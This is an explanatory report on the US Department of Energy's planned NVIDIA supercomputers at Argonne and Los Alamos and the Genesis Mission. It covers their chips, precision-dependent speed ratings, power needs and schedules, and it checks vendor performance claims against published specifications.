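# The US Department of Energy's NVIDIA supercomputers at Argonne and Los Alamos: Equinox, Solstice, Mission and Vision

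## What was announced in October 2025, and how is it tied to the Genesis Mission?

The US Department of Energy (DOE) and its corporate partners announced four supercomputers, Equinox, Solstice, Mission and Vision, on 28 October 2025 at an NVIDIA conference in Washington. Equinox and Solstice will be at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, and Mission and Vision at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. All four use NVIDIA chips, and DOE wants them to bring artificial intelligence (AI) into research that has long relied on physics simulation. Four weeks later, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to apply AI to science, and DOE has since presented the Argonne machines as part of it.

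DOE owns 17 national laboratories. In October 2025 their machines held the top three places on the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, according to ITPro's *US Department of Energy's supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox*. They were El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) runs Argonne's supercomputers for outside researchers. Los Alamos works under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), DOE's nuclear weapons agency, so much of its computing is secret. Besides NVIDIA, the companies involved are Oracle, which rents out computing from its data centres, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which builds complete supercomputers.

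### Chips, exaflops and precision

A supercomputer links thousands of processors through a fast network. Some are CPUs, general-purpose processors like the one in a laptop. Others are GPUs, which do many calculations in parallel and handle most AI work. NVIDIA sells its GPUs in generations: Hopper, then Blackwell, then Vera Rubin, which combines Vera CPUs with Rubin GPUs.

Makers state the speed of such machines in exaflops. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, and a petaflop is a thousandth of that. The figure means little without the numerical precision, the number of bits used to represent each number. Traditional simulation mostly uses 64 bits, because rounding errors can build up over a long calculation. AI models can work with much lower precision, down to 4 bits, which lets a chip calculate far faster.

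Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, shows how much a speed rating depends on numerical precision. OLCF, the laboratory's computing centre, rates Lux at 40 exaflops with 4-bit numbers, 20 exaflops with 8-bit numbers and 317 petaflops with 64-bit numbers. The highest figure is about 126 times the lowest on the same hardware. These ratings are theoretical maximums, roughly the top speed of one chip multiplied by the number of chips. On the Top500's 64-bit test, Lux reached 220.79 petaflops, about 70% of its 64-bit rating. Most of the 2025 publicity used "AI exaflops", which measure speed at low precision and are not comparable with the 64-bit figures for Frontier or El Capitan.

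### The announcements of 28 October 2025

DOE has usually bought and run its own supercomputers. A laboratory sets the technical requirements, companies bid, the winner builds the machine with federal money, and laboratory staff operate it and allocate computing time to researchers. Oak Ridge has, by its own count, deployed seven flagship machines since 2004, and each of the last four once ranked as the world's fastest.

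For Argonne, DOE proposed a different model, a partnership in which government and companies share both the investment and the computing time. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in GovCIO's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* that the government would neither design nor build the biggest new machines. Companies had always done most of the building, so the main change is in who funds the machines and who gets to use them.

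The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) described a three-phase plan for Argonne. Oracle would immediately give DOE researchers access to AI computing on Hopper and Blackwell chips. Construction of Equinox, with 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, would also begin immediately, and DOE expected delivery in 2026. Solstice, with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, would be the largest AI supercomputer in any DOE laboratory. NVIDIA (2025) promised Equinox for the first half of 2026 and said the two machines would together provide 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance", but did not name the precision. Neither NVIDIA nor DOE gave a date for Solstice. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* put Solstice's electrical power at 200 megawatts.

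Both machines are for open science, meaning research whose results scientists can publish. DOE expects researchers to train large AI models on them and to use those models as agents, which carry out a series of research tasks with little supervision. Argonne also plans to connect the machines to experimental facilities such as its Advanced Photon Source, which produces intense X-rays for studying materials.

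The Los Alamos announcement was less detailed. NNSA (2025) said that the laboratory had selected HPE and NVIDIA to develop both machines. Mission will help scientists assess and modernise nuclear weapons without test explosions, and Vision will extend NNSA's work on AI for security, energy and science. In a second release, NVIDIA (2025) said that both would use its Vera Rubin platform and that Mission was due in late 2027 and would be used for classified work. Vision follows Venado, an existing Los Alamos computer for unclassified research. NVIDIA did not disclose speeds or GPU counts, but Dion Harris, who heads its data-centre product marketing, promised to provide the configurations later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils Vera Rubin supercomputers for Los Alamos National Laboratory*.

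The table gives the plans as first stated. The partners have since changed the chips for Solstice, and the Argonne schedule has slipped.

| Machine | Site | Company partners | Chip | GPUs | Purpose | First promised date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox | Argonne | NVIDIA, Oracle | Blackwell | 10,000 | AI for open science | First half of 2026 (NVIDIA); 2026 (Department of Energy) |
| Solstice | Argonne | NVIDIA, Oracle | Blackwell | 100,000 | AI for open science, plus use by industry | None given |
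| Mission | Los Alamos | HPE, NVIDIA | Vera Rubin | Not disclosed | Classified nuclear weapons work | Late 2027 |
| Vision | Los Alamos | HPE, NVIDIA | Vera Rubin | Not disclosed | Unclassified AI and science | None given |

NVIDIA counted seven new systems that day. The other three, Tara, Minerva and Janus, are smaller Argonne machines that belong to an earlier partnership, not the Oracle deal. Argonne explained their purposes in ALCF's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*, although ITPro reported that nothing was known of them beyond their names and location. Minerva, which Argonne is building with NVIDIA and the technology firm World Wide Technology, is for inference, the running of AI models after their training. Tara is also for inference, and Argonne wants it to work alongside the laboratory's existing exascale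 computing. Janus, from HPE and NVIDIA, is for training people in AI and supercomputing. Argonne gave no GPU counts or dates for any of the three. NVIDIA gave the figure of 2,200 exaflops for Equinox and Solstice alone, though some headlines applied it to all seven systems.

### The AMD machines at Oak Ridge

A day earlier, on 27 October, DOE had announced two machines for Oak Ridge with chips from AMD, NVIDIA's rival. Lux is intended for quick deployment. Discovery is due for delivery in 2028, according to OLCF's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025). Roach (2026) reported in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* that the two machines make up a $1 billion deal between AMD and DOE.

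AMD had promised Lux for early 2026. The machine entered the Top500 on 16 November 2026, in 14th place, and four days later *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) described it as the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live. So AMD's machine went live before Equinox, although it was more than half a year late.

Lux is also a working example of the partnership model. AMD invests alongside DOE, and Oak Ridge operates the machine. Each node is one server with eight GPUs, and Lux provides 3.5 million node-hours a year. Half of that time goes to the Genesis Mission. The other half is for paying users, public or private, and AMD takes part of it for its own development and testing. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, or about 40 nodes running continuously.

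### The Genesis Mission order

The words "Genesis Mission" appear in none of the releases of 28 October. DOE tied the Argonne machines to two earlier executive orders, which are presidential directives to federal agencies: one on faster federal permits for data centres, the other on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. President Trump signed the Genesis order, EO 14363, on 24 November. The relabelling came afterwards, and ALCF's *Genesis Mission* page now lists Solstice and Equinox as "Genesis Mission Systems". Officials may well have been drafting the order while they negotiated with NVIDIA and Oracle. Still, the public sequence is plain: the computers came first and the programme adopted them. (The Los Alamos machine called Mission is a separate thing from the Genesis Mission, despite the shared word.)

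The text, which appears in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), puts the Secretary of Energy in charge of building an American Science and Security Platform. The platform has to bring together:

- supercomputers at the DOE laboratories and secure cloud computing;
- AI models for particular sciences, and agents that can explore designs and evaluate experiments;
- simulation and design software;
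- access to scientific datasets, including the government's own;
- equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI can direct.

The order sets no deadline for delivering a computer. The closest requirement gave the Secretary 90 days, until 22 February 2026, to identify the computing, storage and networking already available to the programme, including industry partners' resources, and any further partnerships that might help. The Secretary also had 60 days to submit at least 20 scientific challenges to the president's science adviser, 120 days to choose initial data and models and plan for adding more, and 240 days to review robotic laboratories. Within 270 days, by 21 August 2026, the Secretary was to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge, if funding allowed. A report to the president is due every year, the first by 24 November 2026.

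It is hard to establish whether DOE kept to these dates, because the order requires it to report within the government, not to the public. The closest public counterpart to the computing inventory is DOE's March 2026 slides, *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, which list 17 initial infrastructure partners for the platform's cloud. The slides are evidence that DOE had done the work by March, but they don't establish that it finished by 22 February.

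The evidence on the 270-day goal is better. GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* covered the launch of the platform's shared cloud in August 2026. Lee described researchers already using the platform at the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. DOE probably met the goal in substance, though the goal's wording, "seek to demonstrate," is easy to satisfy.

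### The platform, the science cloud and the challenges

The platform consists of computers, instruments, data and models across DOE, on both open and classified systems, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* fact sheet. The American Science Cloud is the part that ordinary researchers will use. The Department of Energy's *American Science Cloud* page calls it "federated", meaning that the machines and data stay at their own laboratories while common software connects them. The Transformational AI Models Consortium develops reusable AI software for the platform, and NNSA funds its own teams.

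DOE's slides show the cloud as a stack of layers. The bottom layer consists of physical resources: DOE's supercomputing centres, other laboratory systems and commercial clouds. Above these are services for storing and moving data, finding and adapting AI models, and running large training jobs or simulations. A further layer coordinates AI agents, and common rules govern who may log in and how much computing time they get. A researcher could in principle find a dataset at one laboratory and train a model on it at another without learning how each site works.

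DOE lists Equinox in the bottom layer as an example of the computing capacity that its centres are adding through the new partnerships. The cloud can operate before Equinox is ready because the same layer includes Aurora, Frontier and other existing machines, but a delay to Equinox means less capacity for training models. A timeline in the same slides includes Equinox, Solstice, Lux and Discovery. It omits Mission and Vision because it covers only the computing programme of DOE's Office of Science, and the Los Alamos machines come under NNSA.

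All this is meant to support research on 26 science and technology challenges, which DOE had published by the time of the March slides. They cover energy, discovery science and national security, and some have numerical targets. DOE wants AI to make planning and operating decisions for the electricity grid 20 to 100 times faster. It also hopes to cut the time needed to develop materials from decades to months, and to digitise eight decades of nuclear research into a secure, searchable database. DOE set these goals before most of the projects had begun.

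The order also called for a wider list covering other agencies, and gave the president's science adviser 30 days after DOE's submission to coordinate it. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, announced what appears to be that list. Its additions include the causes of chronic disease and the early detection of biological threats.

### The programme's size

DOE made its first Genesis awards in December 2025, totalling more than $320 million. They funded the start of work on the platform, including the science cloud, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). The stated aim was to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. A $293 million call for research proposals followed, with small awards of $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months and large ones of $6 million to $15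 million over three years. The programme's director, Darío Gil, told Axios that it had drawn more than 5,000 proposals by June 2026, a DOE record (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026).

At a summit in Washington in July 2026, DOE named the first 278 projects and Kratsios spoke of more than $5 billion in federal commitments. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) also lists more than 340 members in the programme's consortium, including 157 companies and 142 universities. Partners have pledged over $800 million more, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) page. Microsoft's share is $60 million, including $40 million in credits for its own cloud and AI services. In October DOE added 12 large awards worth $159 million and six small ones, and counted 297 projects in the programme's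 first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). DOE now often writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI. Only the wording has changed, since the "SI training" speed that Oak Ridge quotes for Lux is the ordinary 8-bit figure.

The $5 billion is for the whole programme, so the price of the four machines can't be worked out from it. It is also a commitment rather than money Congress has appropriated. The Genesis order provided no funds, so the programme has to draw on existing budgets or persuade Congress to add to them. Gil told Axios in June that Congress needed to appropriate more for research and to write the Genesis Mission into law. By November, press reports had accused his office of diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil disputed this in an interview with Zhang (2026),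 *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

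## What are Equinox and Solstice, and how far along are they?

Neither Equinox nor Solstice appears to have opened to researchers by early December 2026. Equinox, the smaller machine, missed NVIDIA's target of the first half of 2026, and DOE's target is the end of the year. Solstice has no public delivery date, and NVIDIA has changed the chip it will use.

### Hardware and sites

Equinox will have 10,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs. NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell design pairs each Grace CPU with two Blackwell GPUs, and the standard rack holds 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs. A fast network inside the rack lets all 72 GPUs work together on one large AI model. If Equinox uses these racks, it will need about 139.

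Ian Buck, who runs NVIDIA's supercomputing business, discussed both Argonne machines with Energy Secretary Wright at the SCSP AI+ Expo in May 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century*, Buck said Equinox has the same GPUs and software that companies use to build today's AI. As an example of the intended work, he described an open-source NVIDIA model trained on 1.5 million physics papers and then on 100,000 papers about fusion. DOE researchers can ask the resulting agent questions about fusion.

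Both machines will be on the Argonne campus, with Equinox in the existing ALCF building, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems*. Argonne does not say which building will house Solstice. The US Department of Energy's March 2026 slides also list a separate future machine, ALCF-4, so Solstice does not seem to replace Argonne's next conventional supercomputer.

The October 2025 plan for Solstice called for 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. By May 2026, NVIDIA was describing Solstice as a Vera Rubin machine with the same number of GPUs, but it did not mention or explain the change. The most likely reason is timing. Solstice had no delivery date, so it could wait for the next generation of chips, and Blackwell would have been old by the time Solstice opened. This is an inference, and cost, supply or the partners' commercial needs could also have contributed.

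### What the AI exaflops measure

NVIDIA first claimed 2,200 AI exaflops for 110,000 GPUs, or 20 petaflops each. That gives 200 exaflops for Equinox and 2,000 for the original Solstice. Buck later claimed 5,000 exaflops for Solstice alone, or 50 petaflops per GPU. Solstice's claimed performance therefore rose 2.5-fold with the same number of GPUs.

NVIDIA did not state the precision for either figure, but both match its chip specifications for 4-bit numbers. It rates a Grace Blackwell GPU at 20 petaflops with 4-bit numbers and "sparsity", a shortcut for models in which half the numbers, in a fixed pattern, are zero. The chip skips the zeros, which raises its rated speed. Many models do not have this pattern, and without it the rating falls to 10 petaflops on the original GB200 and 15 on the later GB300. The 2,200 exaflops would then be 1,100 or 1,650.

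NVIDIA's launch specifications for Rubin, published in January 2026, list 50 petaflops per chip for inference and 35 for training, both at 4 bits. The higher figure depends on the chip compressing data as it works, so the gain varies with the model, but it doesn't require the fixed pattern of zeros. Training is a large part of what DOE wants from Solstice, and the training figure gives a total of 3,500 exaflops for the machine.

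Buck also said at the Expo that NVIDIA had raised performance 30-fold between Hopper and Blackwell, and performance per watt 25-fold. The chips' ratings rose only fivefold, from about 4 petaflops at 8 bits with sparsity for the H100, the main Hopper chip, to 20 at 4 bits for Blackwell. Halving the precision accounts for a factor of two. The 30-fold figure comes from NVIDIA's own comparison of how fast whole racks could run one very large language model. It may describe that job fairly, but it is a poor guide to how much faster Equinox will be at other work.

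### The 64-bit speed

The totals are far smaller at 64-bit precision. NVIDIA rates the GB200 at 40 teraflops per GPU (a teraflop is a thousandth of a petaflop) and Rubin at about 33. The switch to Rubin therefore made Solstice slightly slower for traditional simulation.

| | Equinox (GB200) | Solstice, October 2025 (GB200) | Solstice, May 2026 (Rubin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
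| Headline 4-bit speed | 200 exaflops | 2,000 exaflops | 5,000 exaflops |
| More cautious 4-bit speed | 100 exaflops (no sparsity) | 1,000 exaflops (no sparsity) | 3,500 exaflops (training) |
| 64-bit speed | 0.4 exaflops | 4 exaflops | 3.3 exaflops |

In the table, "Grace Blackwell" is assumed to mean the GB200. If Equinox has the GB300 instead, its 64-bit speed is lower by a factor of 30, at about 0.013 exaflops, because NVIDIA removed most of the 64-bit circuits from that version to make room for AI work. This difference matters to researchers who want to combine AI with simulation on one machine. The headline figure of 20 petaflops per GPU is the same for both versions, so it can't be used to tell which one Argonne is getting.

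Even the faster version would be no substitute for Aurora, Argonne's existing flagship. Aurora scores 1.012 exaflops on the TOP500's 64-bit test, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), a Russian report on the November 2026 list.

### Is Solstice five times the whole TOP500?

At the Expo, Buck said that Solstice's 5,000 exaflops was five times the entire TOP500 list. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) explains that the list ranks machines by Linpack, a test that solves a large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026) gives a combined score of 14.99 exaflops for the 500 machines on the November 2025 list, the latest when Buck spoke.

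The headline figure of 5,000 exaflops is 334 times the published total of 14.99, so Buck cannot have been comparing the two. "Five times" implies a total of about 1,000 exaflops for the list, 67 times its Linpack score. Buck may have been using an estimate of what the same machines could do at low precision. A factor of 67 is believable for such an estimate, because Lux's 4-bit rating is 126 times its 64-bit rating, and many older machines on the list have chips that gain much less from low precision. If so, the claim is roughly right, but it is about AI computing, and NVIDIA hasn't published the calculation.

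The claim is wrong by a wide margin on the measure the TOP500 uses. Solstice's 64-bit rating of 3.3 exaflops is 22% of the November 2025 total. If Solstice achieved the same share of its rating as Lux did, about 70%, it would score 2.3 exaflops, or 15% of that total. The list's total has since grown to 19.57 exaflops, as ServerNews reported. Solstice could still be about as fast at traditional simulation as the current leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, which scored 2.198 exaflops according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

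NVIDIA also offers software that builds 64-bit results out of many low-precision calculations, and says a Rubin GPU can reach about 200 teraflops this way when multiplying matrices. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would reach 20 exaflops, about equal to the whole current list combined. The method helps only some simulations, and even with it Solstice would fall well short of five times the list's total.

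NVIDIA has since announced Rubin HPC, a chip better suited to simulation. It will have more than 50,000 CUDA cores, the general-purpose circuits that can run simulations as well as AI, compared with just over 28,000 in the standard Rubin. It is due in 2028, according to Deutscher (2026) in *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries*. NVIDIA has not linked it to Solstice, and the 50 petaflops per GPU in Buck's figure fit the standard chip.

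### How "record-breaking" is 100,000 GPUs?

In its October 2025 release, NVIDIA called Solstice's 100,000 Blackwell GPUs "record-breaking". They would be a record for DOE, whose largest machine by GPU count, Aurora, has about 64,000. Private industry had already reached that number. Elon Musk's xAI had 100,000 Hopper GPUs running in its Colossus cluster in Memphis in 2024 and about 200,000 the next year. By the time of NVIDIA's release, Oracle, DOE's partner, was building a site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, with plans for more than 400,000 Blackwell GPUs.

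Chip counts understate the computing power of the newer Solstice, because a Rubin GPU is much faster than an H100. Analysts often convert chips into "H100-equivalents". At 8-bit precision without sparsity, the H100 is rated at about 2 petaflops, Blackwell at 5 and Rubin at 17.5. By this measure, the original Solstice was equivalent to 250,000 H100s and the Rubin version to about 875,000.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that companies and governments have now installed the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, according to the Chinese news report *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026). The Rubin version of Solstice would equal just under 6% of that total, and the Blackwell version less than 2%. Five American cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Applying that share to the newer total gives them an average of roughly two million H100-equivalents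 each. Those chips are spread over many sites, so Solstice could still rank among the larger single clusters. Its rank will depend on when it opens, because Epoch AI estimates that the amount of computing added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

Solstice is more unusual for who would get to use it than for its size. Few academic scientists can train models on even 10,000 modern GPUs, so Equinox alone would add a lot of computing power for open research.

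### How much power would Solstice need?

DOE and NVIDIA have not published a power figure for the Rubin version, but an estimate is possible from the racks:

1. At 72 GPUs per rack, 100,000 GPUs need about 1,389 racks.
2. A Grace Blackwell rack draws about 120 kilowatts, so the original Solstice would have needed 167 megawatts for the racks alone.
3. Cooling, storage and the wider network might add 20%, for a total of 200 megawatts. This agrees with the figure that Tom's Hardware gave in October 2025.
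4. Industry estimates for a Vera Rubin rack run from about 190 to 230 kilowatts, depending on how hard the operator drives the chips. The racks would then draw 264 to 319 megawatts.
5. With the same 20% on top, the total is about 320 to 380 megawatts.

The 20% overhead is an assumption, and efficient water cooling could reduce it. Even with no overhead, the Rubin racks would need more than 200 megawatts. If Argonne can supply only 200 megawatts and the overhead is 20%, Solstice could run about 63,000 Rubin GPUs at the lower power setting. Buck still gave the figure as 100,000 in May, which suggests that the partners expect a larger supply or that nobody had yet settled the question publicly.

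By the same method, Equinox's 139 racks would need about 20 megawatts with cooling, roughly half of what Aurora draws at full load, which helps explain why Equinox can go into an existing building. Solstice would need many times more electricity than any machine Argonne has run, and probably a new building and new grid connections.

### The schedule so far

In October 2025, NVIDIA promised that Equinox would be available in the first half of 2026, while the Department of Energy promised only that it would be delivered in 2026. After delivery, a supercomputer usually needs weeks or months of installation and testing before it opens to users.

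In May 2026 NVIDIA said that Equinox was "being stood up now", but on 29 June, a day before NVIDIA's deadline, Argonne National Laboratory's website still described both machines as "in the planning stages". The website may have been out of date, and "stood up" could mean only preparing the room and ordering the racks. Argonne had less reason than NVIDIA to exaggerate, and it has to house the machine. If either statement was accurate, researchers were not about to use Equinox.

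Amir reported on 20 November that Lux was the first Genesis Mission machine to go live. If so, Equinox had presumably not opened by then. Its racks could still have been on site and under test, in which case DOE may yet meet its target. Neither Argonne nor NVIDIA appears to have announced a delivery.

The November TOP500 list, published at the SC26 supercomputing conference in Chicago, is limited evidence of whether Equinox is running. The top ten did not change, and the highest newcomer was South Korea's HANGANG, in 12th place with 342.6 petaflops, according to ServerNews. If Equinox used GB200 chips and matched Lux's efficiency, it would score around 280 petaflops, placing it between HANGANG and Lux. With GB300 chips, it would fall outside the top 100. Entry is also voluntary, and many owners of AI clusters never run the test. Only 27 systems were new to the list, the fewest in its history,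 Xinhua reported. The list's organisers attribute this to new hardware going into AI data centres instead, according to 翁. A working Equinox could therefore be missing from the list, though DOE has usually been keen to enter its machines.

Even less is known about Solstice's timing. The US Department of Energy included it in a chart of planned operations that runs to 2033, and NVIDIA gave no date when it described the Rubin version in May. Rubin is now NVIDIA's flagship chip, so the technology Solstice needs exists. The site will probably be harder, because a building with several hundred megawatts of power normally takes years to plan and connect, and Argonne was still at the planning stage in June.

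## What are Mission and Vision, and how far along are they?

Neither Mission nor Vision is running yet. Los Alamos has received a first test server, expects most of Mission to arrive in September 2027, and plans to start classified work on it in March 2028. Vision has no detailed public schedule.

### What the machines are for

Mission is the fifth Advanced Technology System, NNSA's name for the leading computers in its simulation programme. The programme's calculations replace nuclear test explosions, which the United States stopped in 1992. Weapons age, and factories change the materials and methods they use, so scientists must work out whether an ageing or modified weapon would still perform as intended. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Mission Platform* page also mentions manufacturing defects and possible new delivery vehicles. Los Alamos will share Mission with the other two weapons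 laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

Mission will do only classified work. It will replace Crossroads, an HPE machine with Intel CPUs that will be near the end of its useful life in 2027. The largest jobs are three-dimensional "hero" simulations, which can take months. Los Alamos wants Mission to finish them in days and to run several at once.

Vision will serve unclassified research in materials and nuclear science, energy modelling and biomedicine, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). It follows Venado, which the laboratory installed in 2024. AIwire reported that Venado moved to a classified network in 2025 and now runs OpenAI's reasoning models for national security research. The move probably makes a new unclassified machine more urgent.

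### Why weapons simulations need precision and fast memory

This kind of simulation divides an object into a very large number of small cells and advances them all in tiny time steps. At each step the program calculates several kinds of physics in each cell, such as the flow of material and heat, and passes the results to neighbouring cells. Scientists need 64-bit numbers because accumulated rounding errors could hide the small difference they may be looking for between an aged part and a new one.

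Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can supply each second, often limits the speed of these programs more than arithmetic does. Data for neighbouring cells can be far apart in memory, so the processor fetches a few numbers from scattered places, does a little arithmetic and waits for more. The memory in NVIDIA's Rubin GPU supplies 22 terabytes a second, or 2.75 trillion 64-bit numbers, while the chip can do about 33 trillion 64-bit operations a second. A program has to do about 12 operations on every number it fetches to keep the chip busy, and many simulations do far fewer.

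The weapons codes also branch a lot, meaning different cells need different instructions depending on what is happening in them. GPUs work best when thousands of calculations follow the same instructions, so Los Alamos still wants many CPUs, even in a machine that NVIDIA and HPE promote for AI.

AI could help in two ways. First, scientists can train a model on the results of many simulations and use it to estimate part of a new one much faster, keeping the full calculation for the most important cases. They would still need to check the estimates, especially for designs unlike those in the training data. Second, AI agents could set up simulations, analyze the results and choose what to run next. Los Alamos already has such an agent, URSA, on Venado. NNSA (2026) hopes that the new machines will cut the time needed for discoveries "from months to minutes", but it gave no example.

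### The planned hardware

Both machines will use HPE's Cray GX5000, a system of cabinets, power supplies and server trays. Liquid cooling lets HPE pack the chips more tightly than air cooling would. HPE claims 25% more density than in its previous design, because each cabinet is 900 millimetres wide instead of 1,200. NVIDIA's Quantum-X800 InfiniBand network will link the servers.

Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, doubted that the design was a Cray GX because HPE has its own network, Slingshot, and uses it in Venado. NVIDIA has since named HPE's GX240 blade (a removable server tray) as part of Mission, so the GX label is probably accurate.

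Mission will have three parts, each with a different combination of chips. Los Alamos National Laboratory's June 2026 project newsletter, *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission*, gives the following plan.

| Part of Mission | Chips | Main work | Planned delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlight | Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs, with 72 GPUs linked in each rack | Running large AI models and agents; simulations that need very fast links between GPUs | November 2026 |
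| Ranger | Pairs of Vera CPUs, no GPUs | The largest and most complex 3D simulations | September 2027 |
| Sandstone | Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs, with four GPUs in each server | Training AI models, including some with over 500 billion parameters; medium-sized 3D simulations | September 2027 |

The three parts will share flash storage, with one file system for simulation and another for AI. A scientist could therefore run a simulation on Ranger, train a model on the results with Sandstone, and run the model on Starlight.

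In June 2026 NVIDIA put the number of standalone Vera CPUs in Mission at 2,300. Standalone CPUs are not paired with GPUs, so these are presumably Ranger's. NVIDIA also described a third machine, Veritas, which was not in the October 2025 announcements. It will have about 1,150 standalone Vera CPUs and some servers with Rubin GPUs. Veritas will support research that Los Alamos chooses and funds from its own budget, and will let staff try out technology for the larger systems.

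The partners have not yet published a total GPU count or speed for Mission, Vision or Veritas. A GPU count is available only for Starlight, which Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) describes as two racks. At 72 GPUs per rack, that makes 144. By NVIDIA's ratings, those GPUs have a combined speed of 5 AI exaflops at 8-bit precision with sparsity. Data Center Dynamics' *Los Alamos National Laboratory unveils new Venado supercomputer* reports about 10 AI exaflops for Venado, which matches the combined rating of its 2,560 Hopper GPUs at the same precision. Starlight would thus have half of Venado's AI speed with about an eighteenth of the GPUs.

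### The Vera CPU and the joint design work

Los Alamos has worked with chip and computer makers since 2014 on processors that suit its programs, an arrangement it calls codesign. Its staff measure how the weapons codes use a processor, work with the companies to compare possible designs, and test early versions. The laboratory has concentrated on memory bandwidth and irregular programs because it thinks the commercial market neglects them. For everything else, it relies on what companies already develop for AI and cloud computing.

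Vera is the latest product of this work. It has 88 cores, the units that carry out instructions, and its memory can supply up to 1.2 terabytes of data a second, according to NVIDIA. It is hard to tell how much of the design is due to Los Alamos, since NVIDIA also sells Vera for running AI agents. Vera also has customers outside weapons research, such as the German climate computing centre DKRZ, which has chosen it for its next machine.

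An independent test of an early Vera sample at the University of Bristol supports the emphasis on memory. Moore, Green and McIntosh-Smith (2026), in *NVIDIA Vera*, found that the chip sustained 1,088 gigabytes a second on a standard memory test, against 553 for a recent Intel chip and 332 for one from AMD. Vera was the fastest in most of the programs they ran, and averaged 1.89 times the speed of Grace, NVIDIA's previous CPU. It was slower than the Intel and AMD chips in a few programs that depend more on arithmetic than on memory.

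The Bristol results also show a possible problem for Los Alamos. When a program repeats a pattern, Vera is good at predicting which data the program will need and fetching it early. But with more than 512 megabytes of data in scattered order, Vera's main memory was the slowest to respond among the four chips. The effect on weapons codes will depend on how often their scattered patterns repeat. Los Alamos says its own early results meet its expectations, but it can't publish tests of the classified codes in any detail.

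### How much faster will Mission be?

HPE said in October 2025 that Mission would be four times faster than Crossroads, but it did not name a test or say what kind of speed it meant, such as arithmetic speed or the time to finish a job.

HPE's claim gives a rough idea of Mission's size if it refers to 64-bit arithmetic, which nobody has confirmed. The TOP500 list gives Crossroads a peak of about 40 petaflops. Four times that is 160 petaflops, which would give Mission about 5% of the 64-bit rating of the Rubin version of Solstice. Data Center Dynamics' *Los Alamos National Laboratory installs Crossroads supercomputer* estimated Crossroads' peak at 165 petaflops, but it treated an improvement in memory bandwidth as an improvement in arithmetic speed.

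Los Alamos has also compared Vera with the Intel CPUs in Crossroads:

- On Branson, an open-source program that simulates heat transfer by following large numbers of random particles, Vera was more than three times as fast.
- On work from the URSA research agent, it was seven times as fast.

NVIDIA reported both results without describing the URSA tasks or the test settings. Branson is a real scientific program, but it covers only one kind of physics. An agent's work can include running a language model, writing code and launching simulations, so the sevenfold gain may not apply to a different mix of tasks. The Bristol team's tests can't resolve these doubts because they didn't include the Intel chips in Crossroads, which have high-bandwidth memory.

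The number of chips on each side of the comparison is also unclear. NVIDIA describes a threefold gain for one Vera over one Intel CPU, and Los Alamos gave the same figure in July as a design target. But the June newsletter describes early tests of one Vera against two Crossroads chips. It also includes a separate prediction of a more than threefold gain for one Ranger server over one Crossroads server, across the programs of all three weapons laboratories.

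The difference matters because Ranger will have far fewer CPUs than Crossroads. The TOP500 entry for Crossroads lists 660,800 cores, or 11,800 CPUs with 56 cores each. If each Vera is as fast as three of those CPUs, Ranger's 2,300 Veras equal 6,900 of them, or 58% of Crossroads. If the threefold gain was over a pair of CPUs, each Vera equals six, and Ranger's total equals 13,800, or 17% more than Crossroads. Either way, a fourfold gain for the whole machine would have to come mainly from the GPUs.

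Los Alamos predicts that Sandstone will run simulations of a single kind of physics 13 times as fast as Crossroads, but doesn't say whether it is comparing servers or whole machines. The laboratory has assigned Ranger the most complex weapons codes, which combine several kinds of physics. These codes need little more than recompiling to run on Vera, whereas moving a program to GPUs can mean rewriting much of it. The most complex simulations may therefore gain less than HPE's headline suggests.

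Los Alamos aims to cut hero simulations from months to days, but a server three times as fast would only shorten a three-month job to one month. To get down to days, Los Alamos would also have to spread each job over more of the machine, move parts of it to GPUs or use AI to replace some of the calculation. The June newsletter, however, describes the goal in terms of the whole workflow, including data analysis.

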